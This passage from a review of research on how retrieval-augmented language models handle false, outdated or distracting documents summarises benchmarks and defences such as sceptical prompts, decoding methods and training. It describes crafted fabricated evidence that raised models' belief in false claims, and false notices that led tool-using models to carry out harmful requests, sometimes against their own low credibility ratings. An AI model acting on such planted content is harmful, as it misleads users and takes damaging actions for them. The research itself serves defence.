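| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two Qwen-turbo rows, which use the same model with and without reasoning. Without evidence, reasoning barely changed the model's ratings, so there was no gain in knowledge to offset a loss. With the rewritten evidence, its ratings across all three difficulty levels were 23.1% higher with reasoning than without. Wan and colleagues suspect that reasoning favours coherence within the supplied text over checking that text against stored knowledge.

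They also argue that more capable models are no safer, citing a 119.6% rise in GPT-5's ratings over the three levels. But a percentage increase depends on the starting point, and GPT-5 started low. On the hardest claims, its ratings rose more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, by 1.97 points compared with 1.68, but still ended slightly lower. When the researchers asked for advice on 800 practical questions, the fabricated evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations and 37.6% of those from Qwen2.5 72B, a weaker model.

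Their claim that susceptibility grows with size is weaker still and rests on one pair of models. After the rewriting, Qwen2.5 72B rated the false claims 4.8% higher than Qwen2.5 32B did, but it had also rated them higher before receiving any evidence. On the hardest claims, the evidence raised the larger model's ratings by 1.29 points and the smaller model's by 1.79, so by that measure the larger model was more resistant.

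The first drafts hardly changed the models' ratings and even lowered GPT-5's. The models were therefore checking the evidence to some extent, and the rewriting removed the flaws they could detect. Human experts had trouble too, judging the rewritten evidence credible in 89.5% of cases.

A high rating for such evidence isn't necessarily a reasoning error, because the models didn't receive the original news article. Every claim in the main test was also false. Without true claims and honest evidence for comparison, the test can't distinguish gullibility from reasonable trust in evidence that looks credible.

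Reasoning became an advantage once the model received warnings about the evidence. The researchers had GPT-4.1 describe the apparent intent behind each piece of evidence, for example that it cited facts selectively, and put this description before the evidence. Qwen-turbo's rating with reasoning then fell from 4.05 to 2.71, the lowest of the four models in that test. GPT-4.1 may have been unusually good at spotting evidence it had written. When Qwen2.5 72B wrote the warnings, the rating fell only to 3.45. The researchers added warnings only to fabricated evidence, so the results don't show whether warnings would also make a model distrust honest evidence.

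### Newer and larger models

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on FakeContext-Bench, a set of 3,500 questions based on 700 false theories in seven subjects, including physics, history and computer science. Each prompt states a false rule, gives several worked examples that follow it, and then asks a question the model should answer from standard textbook knowledge. The prompt contains hints that the rule is, for instance, somebody's personal theory, but it doesn't call the rule false or tell the model to ignore it.

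The main measure covers only the answers that match either the textbook or the false rule:

$$\text{reality rate} = \frac{N_{\text{textbook}}}{N_{\text{textbook}} + N_{\text{false rule}}}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 55.08%. Kimi K3 reached 44.78%, Qwen3.8-Max 42.39%, GLM-5.3 40.67%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 37.13% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.56%. Of all its answers, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the textbook answer in 49.57% and the false rule's answer in 40.43%. It is newer than the OpenAI models in the other experiments described here, so the weakness isn't confined to older systems.

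Size alone didn't help within one family. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3 base models ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on a separate test of learning from valid examples rose from 44.85% to 72.25%, but the reality rate fell from 27.58% to 24.12%. A drop of 3.5 points over a more than twentyfold increase in size is too small to support a strong claim that larger models are worse on this measure, but it gives no sign that they are better.

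These percentages are weaker evidence about retrieval than they seem, because most of the effect comes from the worked examples. Removing the examples raised the reality rate of the Qwen3 base models by an average of 29.83 points, while removing only the statement of the false rule raised it by 7.53. A typical retrieved passage is more like the statement than a series of solved problems. Users who do supply solved problems usually want the model to continue the pattern. The benchmark is closer to a system that retrieves past support tickets or model answers, where a repeated mistake would look like an established procedure.

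The tendency to follow examples also depends on training. Two existing methods for making models better at learning from examples lowered the share of textbook answers by up to 14.95 points. Li and colleagues then trained models on a mix of cases where the demonstrated rule applied and cases where it didn't, and the share rose above that of the untrained models. Training a model to use its context better can therefore make it easier to mislead, unless the training also covers context that the model should reject.

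More capable models don't necessarily use more cautious wording either. In Yigit-Sert's test with encyclopedic false passages, GPT-4o seemed to adopt false information more assertively than Llama 3.1 8B when few of the passages were false, but not when false passages dominated.

### When the search simply misses

The most favourable results for reasoning models come from ordinary retrieval failures. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles and the web pages they cite. Eight models answered each question from a retriever's five top-ranked pages, and the prompt encouraged them to say "I don't know" when necessary. Retrieval counted as incorrect if any page needed for the answer was missing from the top five, which happened for about a quarter of the questions. The retrieved pages were not deliberately false.

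The first three columns of figures below cover all questions with incorrect retrieval. The last column gives the share that the model still answered correctly among those it could answer without documents.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Known answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 55.4 | 18.1 | 26.5 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5 mini (reasoning) | 45.3 | 15.4 | 39.3 | 88.2 |
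| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 41.3 | 25.2 | 33.5 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 35.7 | 25.7 | 38.6 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 | 31.0 | 30.6 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38.4 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 76.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3 | 36.6 | 30.1 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.7 | 18.3 | 52.0 | 68.2 |

The reasoning models gave wrong answers 21% of the time on average, and the others 30%. Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason before answering, also made few errors, but only because it declined to answer more than half of the questions.

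Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from recognising false premises in questions, which is unrelated to retrieval. A fifth of the questions contain a false premise, which the software created by changing a surname, date, country or quantity. Even with documents, GPT-4.1 recognised only 2.8% of these, while GPT-5 recognised 50.5%. The last column of the table excludes such questions, and the reasoning models still kept 82% to 90% of the answers they knew, compared with 68% to 78% for the other models. However, by a rough estimate from the closed-book scores, each of these figures is based on only 15 to 75 questions, and the researchers ran the test once.

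Reasoning made less difference when neither the model's memory nor the retrieved set was adequate. GPT-5 answered 53.7% of those questions correctly, gpt-oss-120b 54.1%, and GPT-4.1 mini, without reasoning, 54.2%. These scores are surprisingly high for questions with missing evidence, and Do and colleagues suggest that other pages in the top five also contained the answer, or enough hints for the model to deduce or recall it. The comparison is still consistent with the idea that reasoning mainly helps a model keep an answer it already has.

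The models also reasoned in fewer tokens when they had documents than when they answered the same questions closed-book. This saves money when the documents are right, but it may also mean the models do less checking when the documents are wrong. The study didn't test this possibility.

### Why the results disagree

These experiments differ in how carefully the misleading text was crafted, what the models had already learned, and what instructions the prompt contained.

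The quality of the misleading text matters. GPT-5 rated the hardest claims at 1.72 with a first draft of the evidence and at 3.91 with the third revision, with nothing else changed. Differences in the quality of the misleading text also explain much of the apparent conflict between Wan and colleagues and Do and colleagues. An unhelpful web page contains no argument for a particular wrong answer, so a model can resist it without detecting a lie. A model that does well when pages are missing may still be misled by false ones.

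Prior knowledge matters too, but models that have it don't always use it to overrule misleading text. The rewriting in *The Facade of Truth* removed the statements a model could have refuted from memory, which left reasoning little to work with. FakeContext-Bench, however, asks about standard textbook principles, and even the best of the six models chose the false rule's answer in 45% of the cases that the measure counts. Qwen3 8B could answer 96% of the science questions on its own, but its score fell 16 to 19 points when it was given one misleading note.

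The effect of the prompt is harder to isolate. The web-page test offered the models a way to decline, the news test asked them to rate a claim together with its evidence, and the science test required them to choose from a list. None of these studies gave models the same documents with different instructions about whether to trust them. The warnings in *The Facade of Truth* come closest, and they changed the ratings considerably. Wu, Wu and Zou's older comparison of a strict and a loose prompt for GPT-4 also suggests that instructions matter.

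A decisive experiment would first record which questions a model can answer without retrieval. It would then ask the same questions with and without reasoning, under strict and permissive prompts, with evidence that is missing, crudely falsified or carefully falsified. Research so far suggests that reasoning helps most when the model can answer without retrieval or has a second source, and something in the prompt also leads it to check the evidence. Reasoning is most likely to hurt when the only evidence is false, coherent and consistent with everything the model learned in training.

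### More effort when the evidence is missing

*One Size Does Not Fit All!* (Anand, Santra and colleagues, 2026) varies the retriever and the amount of reasoning separately, which helps show whether longer reasoning can make up for a needed document that the retriever missed. One of its test sets, MuSiQue, has questions that require two to four facts from different documents. The table shows the percentage of questions for which GPT-OSS 20B gave exactly the expected answer.

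| Retriever | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 7.1 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Embedding search with reranking | 19.5 | 21.1 | 22.8 |

Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the score by 7% with the weak retriever and by 16.9% with the strong one. Because the scores are low, these gains are only 0.5 and 3.3 points. Switching from the weak retriever to the strong one at low effort added 12.4 points.

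The same comparison on another question set, HotpotQA, also measured time. Keyword search with high effort took 1.02 seconds per question and answered 30.2% of questions exactly. The strong retriever with low effort took 1.04 seconds and answered 44.0% exactly. For a developer with about one second per question, the better retriever was therefore a better choice than higher effort.

Anand and colleagues conclude that reasoning can't compensate for poor retrieval. The MuSiQue results fit that conclusion, but the effect of reasoning varies with the questions and the model. On HotpotQA, high effort gave GPT-OSS similar relative gains with the weak retriever (about 18%) and the strong one (about 17%). On FRAMES, a harder set that includes calculations and questions about time, more effort lowered GPT-OSS's score from 14.2% to 12.1% with the weak retriever and from 19.4% to 17.6% with the strong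 one. But Qwen3 8B did better on FRAMES with reasoning than without.

Poor retrieval can also keep a model from using knowledge it has. Gemma 4 26B gave exact answers to 9.4% of MuSiQue questions without documents, but only 4.4% with documents from keyword search. Switching on its reasoning recovered almost none of this loss, raising the score to 4.5%. The loss was avoidable in principle, unless a difference between the prompts caused it.

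Retrieving more documents is another way to look for missing evidence. When Do and colleagues passed more pages to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, the models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often. The extra pages seem to have made both models more likely to answer even when the needed page was still absent.

### Distracting documents and strong reasoners

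Extra documents can hurt even when the needed evidence is present. For *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), doctoral students wrote research questions from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. Fourteen models answered the questions with no documents, with only the relevant documents, and with the relevant documents plus unhelpful papers on the same topic. None of the added papers was false. The table gives the accuracy of some of the models in percent.

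| Model | No documents | Relevant documents only | Full set with distracting papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 64.2 | 68.3 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 60.5 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 66.9 | 57.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 52.0 | 40.0 |
| Average of all 14 | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |

All 14 models did better with the relevant documents than with none, but 12 of them did worse with the full set than with no documents at all. The exceptions were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Without documents, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored within two points of each other, yet the distracting papers lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 0.3 points and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's by 14.6. A model's score without documents therefore didn't predict how much the distracting papers would affect it. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was also less affected than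 the stronger Gemini 3 Pro Preview. GPT-5.1 lost 9.9 points, far more than GPT-5.2, so a newer version from the same company can be a large improvement.

Ying and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' written reasoning. They describe models that, once given documents, abandon a workable approach from memory and then fail to build a sound argument from the documents. A related test suggests that finding the right idea is only part of the difficulty. When the researchers replaced the documents with a list of the necessary concepts and theorems, average accuracy rose to 75.4%, but the models still sometimes applied the concepts in the wrong order or used only some of them.

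The size of the losses is uncertain because the researchers shortened long inputs to 30,000 characters by cutting out the middle. If this limit applied to all the papers combined, the distracting papers could have pushed needed passages out of the prompt, and some of the loss would be due to missing text. But the researchers shortened inputs the same way for every model, so this alone can't explain why GPT-5.2 lost almost nothing and Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost so much.

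## Teaching a generator when to distrust a document

Longer reasoning helps against a false document only if the generator checks the document at some point, and developers mostly build generators to rely on what they retrieve. Making generators rely less on documents could protect them from false or outdated ones, but it conflicts with the purpose of retrieval, because a generator should follow the document when the model's memory is outdated.

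Suppose a model's training text ends in December 2023. A user asks whether American courts must defer to federal agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine. The model learned that they must, but a retrieved page reports that the Supreme Court overruled the doctrine in 2024. Another user asks whether doctors recommend vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures. That advice was once standard but has since been withdrawn or narrowed. The model learned the newer guidance, but the retriever returns an old leaflet.

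Suppose the model follows a document whenever the weight $w$ it gives to documents exceeds the strength of its memory on the question. A prompt or extra training can raise or lower $w$, but a uniform change applies to both questions.

| Weight given to documents | *Chevron* (the document is right) | Vitamin D (the memory is right) |
|---|---|---|
| Below the strength of both memories | wrong | right |
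| Above both | right | wrong |
| In between, with the stronger memory on vitamin D | right | right |
| In between, with the stronger memory on *Chevron* | wrong | wrong |

A uniform weight can get both answers right only if the model's memory is stronger on vitamin D than on *Chevron*. The reverse is more likely, because *Chevron* was settled law for four decades and appears in a lot of text. To do better, the generator needs a signal that differs between the two documents, such as whether the rule in each one still applies.

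### Documents that used to be right

Ahmed and colleagues tested this problem with their 317 reversals of once-correct statements: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For each reversal, they prepared two documents in the same format, one with the current answer and one with the former answer. Each document gives little more than a year and a recommended approach. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched the final human labels in 185 of 200 sampled cases.

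The models need current documents. All 12 models in the medical test did well on reversals that were years old. But on recent ones, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 87% correctly from memory, GPT-4o 76% and Qwen2.5 7B 61%. When six open models received the current document, each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions.

The models followed outdated documents too. The next table shows the override rate on medical questions for two small models, Qwen and Llama, under four versions of the prompt. It covers the questions each model answered correctly closed-book in every version, 51 for Qwen and 53 for Llama.

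| Document's label | Instruction to follow the document | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year only | no | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" | no | 61% | 34% |
| Year only | yes | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" | yes | 76% | 66% |

With the plain label, the instruction to follow the document when it conflicts with prior knowledge caused 19 more errors in each model and corrected none. Those extra errors don't show gullibility, since the prompt required them. The rates of 30% and 37% are a better measure of how often the models defer without being told to. The higher rates with the instruction still matter in practice, because many developers write similar instructions, including the stricter one to answer only from the context.

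Larger models were no safer overall. When instructed to follow the document, Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers and the 8B version lost 66%, but on software the 70B model lost 17% and the 8B model 29%. Without documents, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered at least 92% of the questions in each subject correctly. One outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It lost 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, samples too small for a reliable comparison. The study's main tests included the instruction to follow the document, so following it may explain part of the medical loss.

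Llama 70B's medical results show how the two aims trade off. It answered 64 of the 87 questions correctly from memory, all 87 with current documents, and about 6 with outdated ones. The last figure assumes that an outdated document never corrected an error. If a share $e$ of the documents is outdated, following them gives $87(1-e)+6e$ correct answers, which equals the 64 from memory when $e$ is about 28%. Below that share, a model that always follows its documents does better than one that ignores them, even though it gets nearly every question with an outdated document wrong.

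### Missing information and unused information

An outdated document and a current one usually recommend different things, so a model might react to the content and not to whether it still applies. To separate the two, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals with a documented end date for the old rule. They gave the model the same old evidence twice, once with an evaluation date before the rule ended and once with a date after it. The model had to choose between the old answer and the new one. Their measure is

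$$G = R_{\text{valid}} - R_{\text{superseded}}$$

where $R$ is the share of cases in which the model gives the old answer. A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and a model that ignores the change of date scores 0. In two further versions, the prompt also stated when the evidence stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
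|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Qwen 72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of 50 cases with only the dates, and in all 50 with the end date.

Comparing these versions helps separate missing information from unused information. Two dates show how old a recommendation is but not whether anyone has withdrawn it. In the dates-only version, the model therefore had to recall when the rule changed, so some failures may reflect missing information. When the prompt supplied the end date, the large models used it almost perfectly, but the small models often failed even though they had the information.

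The override tests also suggest that the model fails to use information it has, because they include only questions it could answer from memory. But a model may have learned a recommendation without learning how recent it is, so a document with a date can reasonably seem more trustworthy.

Models can also judge a document correctly and then follow it anyway. In separate prompts, the two small models labelled each medical document as current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen 7B labelled 86 of the 87 current documents as current, but only 10 of the 87 outdated documents as current. Among the questions it could answer from memory, it labelled 49 outdated documents as uncertain. When told to follow the documents, it still gave the withdrawn recommendation in 33 of those 49 cases and another wrong or unclear answer in 3.

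If a system had used Qwen's label to choose between the document and memory, it could have kept all 49 of those answers and would have rejected only one current document. The same rule would work poorly with Llama 8B, which labelled all 87 outdated documents superseded but also 39 of the current ones. Qwen's good result may also rest on a shortcut, such as distrusting any document with an early year, which would fail on old advice that still applies.

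Changing the model's internal state directly did not help. Ahmed and colleagues looked for a direction in Qwen 7B's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separates current answers from superseded ones. Pushing the activations in that direction corrected at most 2 of 14 new errors in medicine and 1 of 14 in law, no better than pushing them in random directions. A much stronger push changed most of the outputs but didn't reliably correct them.

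They also tried sorting out the dates before generation. For each question, the retriever could choose among one current and two outdated documents, and a re-ranker scored them by

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{similarity}+\text{recency}}{2}+\frac{\text{replacement}}{10}$$

Similarity measures how closely the document matches the question, recency is the document's year rescaled to between 0 and 1, and replacement is 1 if the document mentions replacing earlier advice and 0 otherwise. With correct dates, re-ranking reduced overrides by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen 7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. More than half of the answers tested were still overridden. For example, GPT-4o's rate in medicine fell from 62.1% to 52.9%. Without dates, the gains were small and could have been due to chance. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document.

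### Telling the model to be sceptical

A developer can also warn the model that its documents may be wrong. Jin, Yang and Chen tested such a prompt in *When Context Misleads: Intent-Guided Decoding for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (not the paper by Li and colleagues whose title begins the same way). Their "truth" prompt tells the model to treat the context as possibly misleading and put factual correctness first, while their "strict" prompt tells it to answer only according to the context.

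The false documents came from three question sets. One, NQ-Swap, consists of real questions and passages, with the answer in each passage replaced by a different one. Qwen2.5 14B answered 91.5% of these questions correctly closed-book but only 42.0% with the altered passages, despite the truth prompt, so at least 54% of its correct answers became wrong. On CounterFact, a set of simple facts paired with false passages, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 36.0%.

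The truth prompt had some effect. Under the strict prompt, Qwen gave the false answer to every CounterFact question, so the 36% it got right under the truth prompt were due to the changed instruction. The warning also did little harm to accuracy on clean documents. Across three ordinary question sets, Qwen averaged 86.2% with the truth prompt and 85.9% with the strict one. Of the other four models, only Mistral 7B lost more than a point, falling from 74.8% to 71.9%. Even so, averaged over the five models and the three false-document sets, 57.9% of answers under the truth prompt repeated the false passage and 25.8% were correct. The remaining 16.3% include both refusals and other wrong answers, so the models can't have abstained often.

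Warnings can do much more harm when the model has to act. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and changed schedules, each paired with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. The models were asked to rate how credible each notice was, then carry out its request with simulated tools. The table gives the percentage of requests they carried out, with and without a warning about misinformation.

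| Model | False notices, no warning | False notices, warning | Genuine notices, no warning | Genuine notices, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 53 | 96 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83 | 79 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 52 | 99 | 92 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29 | 7 | 89 | 48 |

The warning made Gemini the safest of the five on false notices, but it also stopped Gemini from doing nearly half of the genuine tasks it would otherwise have done. The trade-off was much better for Gemma 27B, which had 20 points less harm and lost 7 points on genuine notices. The false notices about schedules and locations depended on facts the models could not know, so a model that refused them had little basis for accepting genuine ones.

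As in the test with outdated documents, the models often acted against their own judgement. When Gemini had rated a false notice 3 or lower on the seven-point scale, it still carried out the request 27% of the time, and the other models did so 63% to 99% of the time. Asking for the rating acted as a mild warning, since harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points without it. The user's instruction mattered more. When users only forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, but completion of genuine tasks fell by a similar proportion.

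Wan and colleagues tailored the warning to each piece of evidence by describing its apparent intent, which reduced belief in false claims. To show that a model can recognise such intent, they report that GPT-5 classified about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim. But honest evidence also supports its claim, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 can recognise deceptive intent.

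### Shifting the balance during decoding

Because the truth prompt left most of the remembered answers unused, Jin, Yang and Chen tried to recover them while the model writes. Their method, intent-guided decoding, runs the same model on several versions of the prompt. The user version is the original prompt with its documents. The context version contains a short extract and an instruction to follow it. For the memory version, the method averages predictions from three differently worded prompts without documents.

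The method first drafts one short answer from the context and another from memory. If the two differ, it outputs the memory answer straight away when three conditions hold: the memory prompts agree well enough with each other, they give the memory answer at least three times the likelihood of the context answer after adjusting for length, and the original prompt does not favour the context answer.

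In all other cases, the method adjusts the probability of each possible next token $v$ at each step $t$:

$$\log P(v)=\log U(v)+\lambda_t\,\big[\log C(v)-\log M(v)\big]+\text{constant}$$

Here $U$, $C$ and $M$ are the probabilities of the token under the user, context and memory versions, and $P$ is the adjusted probability. The constant makes the adjusted probabilities add up to 1. A positive $\lambda_t$ favours tokens that are more likely under the context version than under the memory version, and a negative one does the reverse. For example, suppose the user version gives a false name a probability of 0.7 and the true name 0.3, the context version gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the memory version gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Setting $\lambda_t=-0.5$ raises the true name's probability from 0.3 to 0.72, while $\lambda_t=+0.5$ lowers it to about 0.07.

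Three things determine $\lambda_t$. It stays at zero when the context and memory versions predict similar tokens, so most ordinary text remains unchanged. Its sign depends on the prompt and on how concentrated each version's predictions are:

$$\pi_t=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{d}{1-d}+\log\frac{r_{\text{ctx},t}}{r_{\text{mem},t}}\right),\qquad \lambda_t\propto 2\pi_t-1$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $r$ is a confidence score that is higher when a version puts most of its probability on a few tokens. The initial trust in the context, $d$, is set to 0.3 for the truth prompt and 0.9 for the strict one. The context version therefore prevails under the truth prompt only if its confidence is more than 2.3 times that of the memory version, while the memory version prevails under the strict prompt only if its confidence is more than nine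 times that of the context version. The method shrinks the adjustment if the extract does little to support the context answer or if the memory prompts disagree with each other.

The table below shows accuracy with the truth prompt, averaged separately over the three clean question sets and the three with false documents. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of questions with false documents above which the gain on those questions outweighs the loss on clean ones.

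| Model | Clean, ordinary decoding | Clean, intent-guided | False, ordinary decoding | False, intent-guided | Share needed to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 84.7 | 82.3 | 17.3 | 65.7 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.2 | 81.4 | 30.0 | 73.9 | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.7 | 79.7 | 35.6 | 58.8 | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.9 | 69.1 | 13.4 | 42.6 | 9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.3 | 77.3 | 32.5 | 56.9 | 14% |

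The gains are large, and for most models the accuracy with false documents comes fairly close to the closed-book level, which is 81.8% for Qwen2.5 14B on the same questions. A simpler method has the model produce one complete answer from memory and another from the context, then choose between them by confidence. For Qwen2.5, this did almost as well on false documents, with 70.1% accuracy, but reached only 59.9% on clean ones. Adjusting individual tokens keeps far more of the benefit of good documents.

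The loss of accuracy on clean documents still matters because false ones may be rare. If 2% of questions retrieve a false document, the table implies that all five models would do better without the method. The settings trade accuracy on one kind of document for accuracy on the other. Using one memory prompt instead of three raises Qwen2.5's accuracy on clean documents from 81.4% to 85.5% but lowers its accuracy on false ones to 54.5%. The method also computes five sets of predictions for each token, so it requires more computation than ordinary decoding.

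The method reduced the share of answers that repeated a false passage from 57.9% to 22.5% and raised the correct share to 58.3%, but it doesn't teach the models to abstain. The remaining share, which combines refusals with other errors, rose only from 16.3% to 19.2%. A model pushed away from a false answer may just give a different wrong answer if it doesn't know the true one.

The tests also omit the hardest part of the trade-off, where a correct new document contradicts a confident but outdated memory, as in the *Chevron* example. The false-document questions mostly ask about established facts that the models remember well. On two of the three clean sets, the models know few of the answers, so they seldom have a strong memory that conflicts with the document. The rule does not measure truth, and under the truth prompt it would tend to favour the old doctrine.

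Under the strict prompt, the same method makes a model follow its documents even more closely. Qwen2.5 14B gave the substituted answer to 63.0% of NQ-Swap questions with ordinary decoding and to 81.0% with the method. This is useful when a user wants to know what a contract or a company policy says, whether or not it is correct. But someone has to choose the prompt before knowing which documents are false.

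### Training models to follow documents

For several years, researchers worried more about models that ignored their documents than about models that trusted them too much. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found a likely reason that models ignore documents. In three widely used collections of instruction-following training data, few examples depended on text supplied by the user, so a model trained on them can learn to give that text less weight.

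Goyal and colleagues described a related effect in 2024, which they called context-parametric inversion. According to the summary in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), training strengthens a model's reliance on memory when the model already knows the answers to many of the training examples. The document and the model's memory agree in these examples, so the model can answer correctly without reading the document, and further training on them rewards recall as much as reading. The resulting model would look robust in a test with false documents, but it would also ignore a correct update.

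The usual remedy was to train the model on documents that contradict its memory and count the document's answer as correct. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* includes such examples to make the model rely on retrieved evidence. *EvidenceRL* (2026) rewards a model for keeping to the evidence, and reports fewer unsupported answers in cardiac diagnosis and legal reasoning. It warns that the method assumes reliable evidence, so errors in the source may pass into otherwise well-supported answers. If training rewards agreement with every document, it does not teach the model to recognize false ones.

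This kind of training can also damage other abilities. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning Vicuna 7B, an early open chatbot, on tasks that depend on a supplied text made it more faithful but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter responses didn't fully explain the drop. *On the Loss of Context-awareness* avoids a permanent shift by adding a special marker to training examples that depend on the context. Developers can then add the marker to a prompt when they want the model to focus on the supplied text. Like the strict prompt, the marker makes the model rely more on that text whether it is true or false.

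### Training models to reject some documents

Li and colleagues trained models on a mix of valid and invalid rules to teach them to trust selectively. In one of their test prompts, a user presents their own theory of mechanics, in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, with three worked examples. The user then asks for the actual average force on a 4 kg object that goes from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The user's rule gives 24 newtons, but the correct calculation uses the change in velocity and gives 8.

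The training data contain matched pairs with the same question. In one version the demonstrated rule is valid, and in the other it conflicts with reality or with the system in use. The correct answer is the same in both, so the model has to work out from the wording whether to apply the rule. Other pairs vary the false rule or how the prompt presents it. Training rewards only the final answer and never labels a rule as valid or invalid.

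The reality rate, the share of textbook answers among those that match either the textbook or the false rule, rose after training from 24.1% to 36.9% for Qwen3 14B and from 20.5% to 43.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. It didn't improve for Qwen3 4B. The trained models still followed the false rule more often than the textbook. They also became better at learning from valid examples, with the first two gaining 4.9 to 6.1 points on a standard test, so the study found no loss of performance when the context was reliable. The method teaches a model to choose between two answers, but the study doesn't test whether the model should sometimes decline to choose.

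The examples with invalid rules were essential. Untrained, Qwen3 8B had a reality rate of 27.5%. This fell to 17.3% when Li and colleagues trained the model only on valid rules, but rose to 34.0% with the full method.

Kanaan and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained two models to handle notices. One version of each model learned from 249 false notices, which it had to refuse, and 249 genuine ones. A control version learned only from genuine notices. The researchers then tested the models on 204 real scams and false claims, most of which asked the reader to do something, and on 203 genuine requests. The table shows the percentage of requests the models carried out.

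| Model and procedure | Harmful, untrained | Harmful, trained on genuine notices only | Harmful, trained on both | Genuine, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rates credibility first | 77.5 | 97.2 | 27.3 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92.2 | 97.9 | 70.9 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, rates credibility first | 86.8 | 98.7 | 15.5 | 83.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 93.6 | 98.7 | 43.8 | 99.0 |

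Training on genuine notices alone made both models more likely to carry out harmful requests. Training on both kinds of notice protected them. The protection was strongest when the models also rated the notice first, but Gemma then refused about one in six genuine requests. Without the rating, both models completed almost all genuine requests but were much less protected. Llama's result without the rating varied so much across three training runs that the true improvement over the control could be zero.

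These models learned to recognise suspicious requests, which often have telltale wording, and they used the same set of tools in training and testing. A false sentence in an encyclopedia article may have no such wording. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether this training would protect a system that answers factual questions.

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) applies the idea to search results. Its 1,300 training questions each need facts from several documents, and the search results mix useful evidence with wrong summaries, facts about a similarly named person or thing, outdated statements, and commands aimed at the model. Some passages are designed to make the model decline a question it could answer, so a policy of abstaining whenever something looks wrong would also fail. The model receives a reward for its answer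 and has no written solutions to copy.

Such training depends on correct document labels. An audit after training found that the program that generated this data could put a sentence that didn't support the answer where trusted evidence belonged. On any affected question, the reward would have encouraged the model to rely on unsupportive evidence, the habit the training was supposed to remove. The researchers left the data and the trained models unchanged.

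## Combining several documents when some are false

Retrievers usually return several documents, so a generator can compare them even if it can't judge any one of them alone. Claude Opus 4.6 did well with Yang, Ma and Du's mixed corpus, while two other models did worse than they did with no documents. How much comparison helps depends on how many of the documents are true, whether the false ones agree with each other, and how the system combines them.

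### A true document beside a false one

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, tested mixtures of true and false documents on 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other health topics, such as whether the drug Dupixent can treat eczema. Human assessors had already identified web pages that agree with the medical consensus and pages that contradict it. The researchers added several types of false page written by language models.

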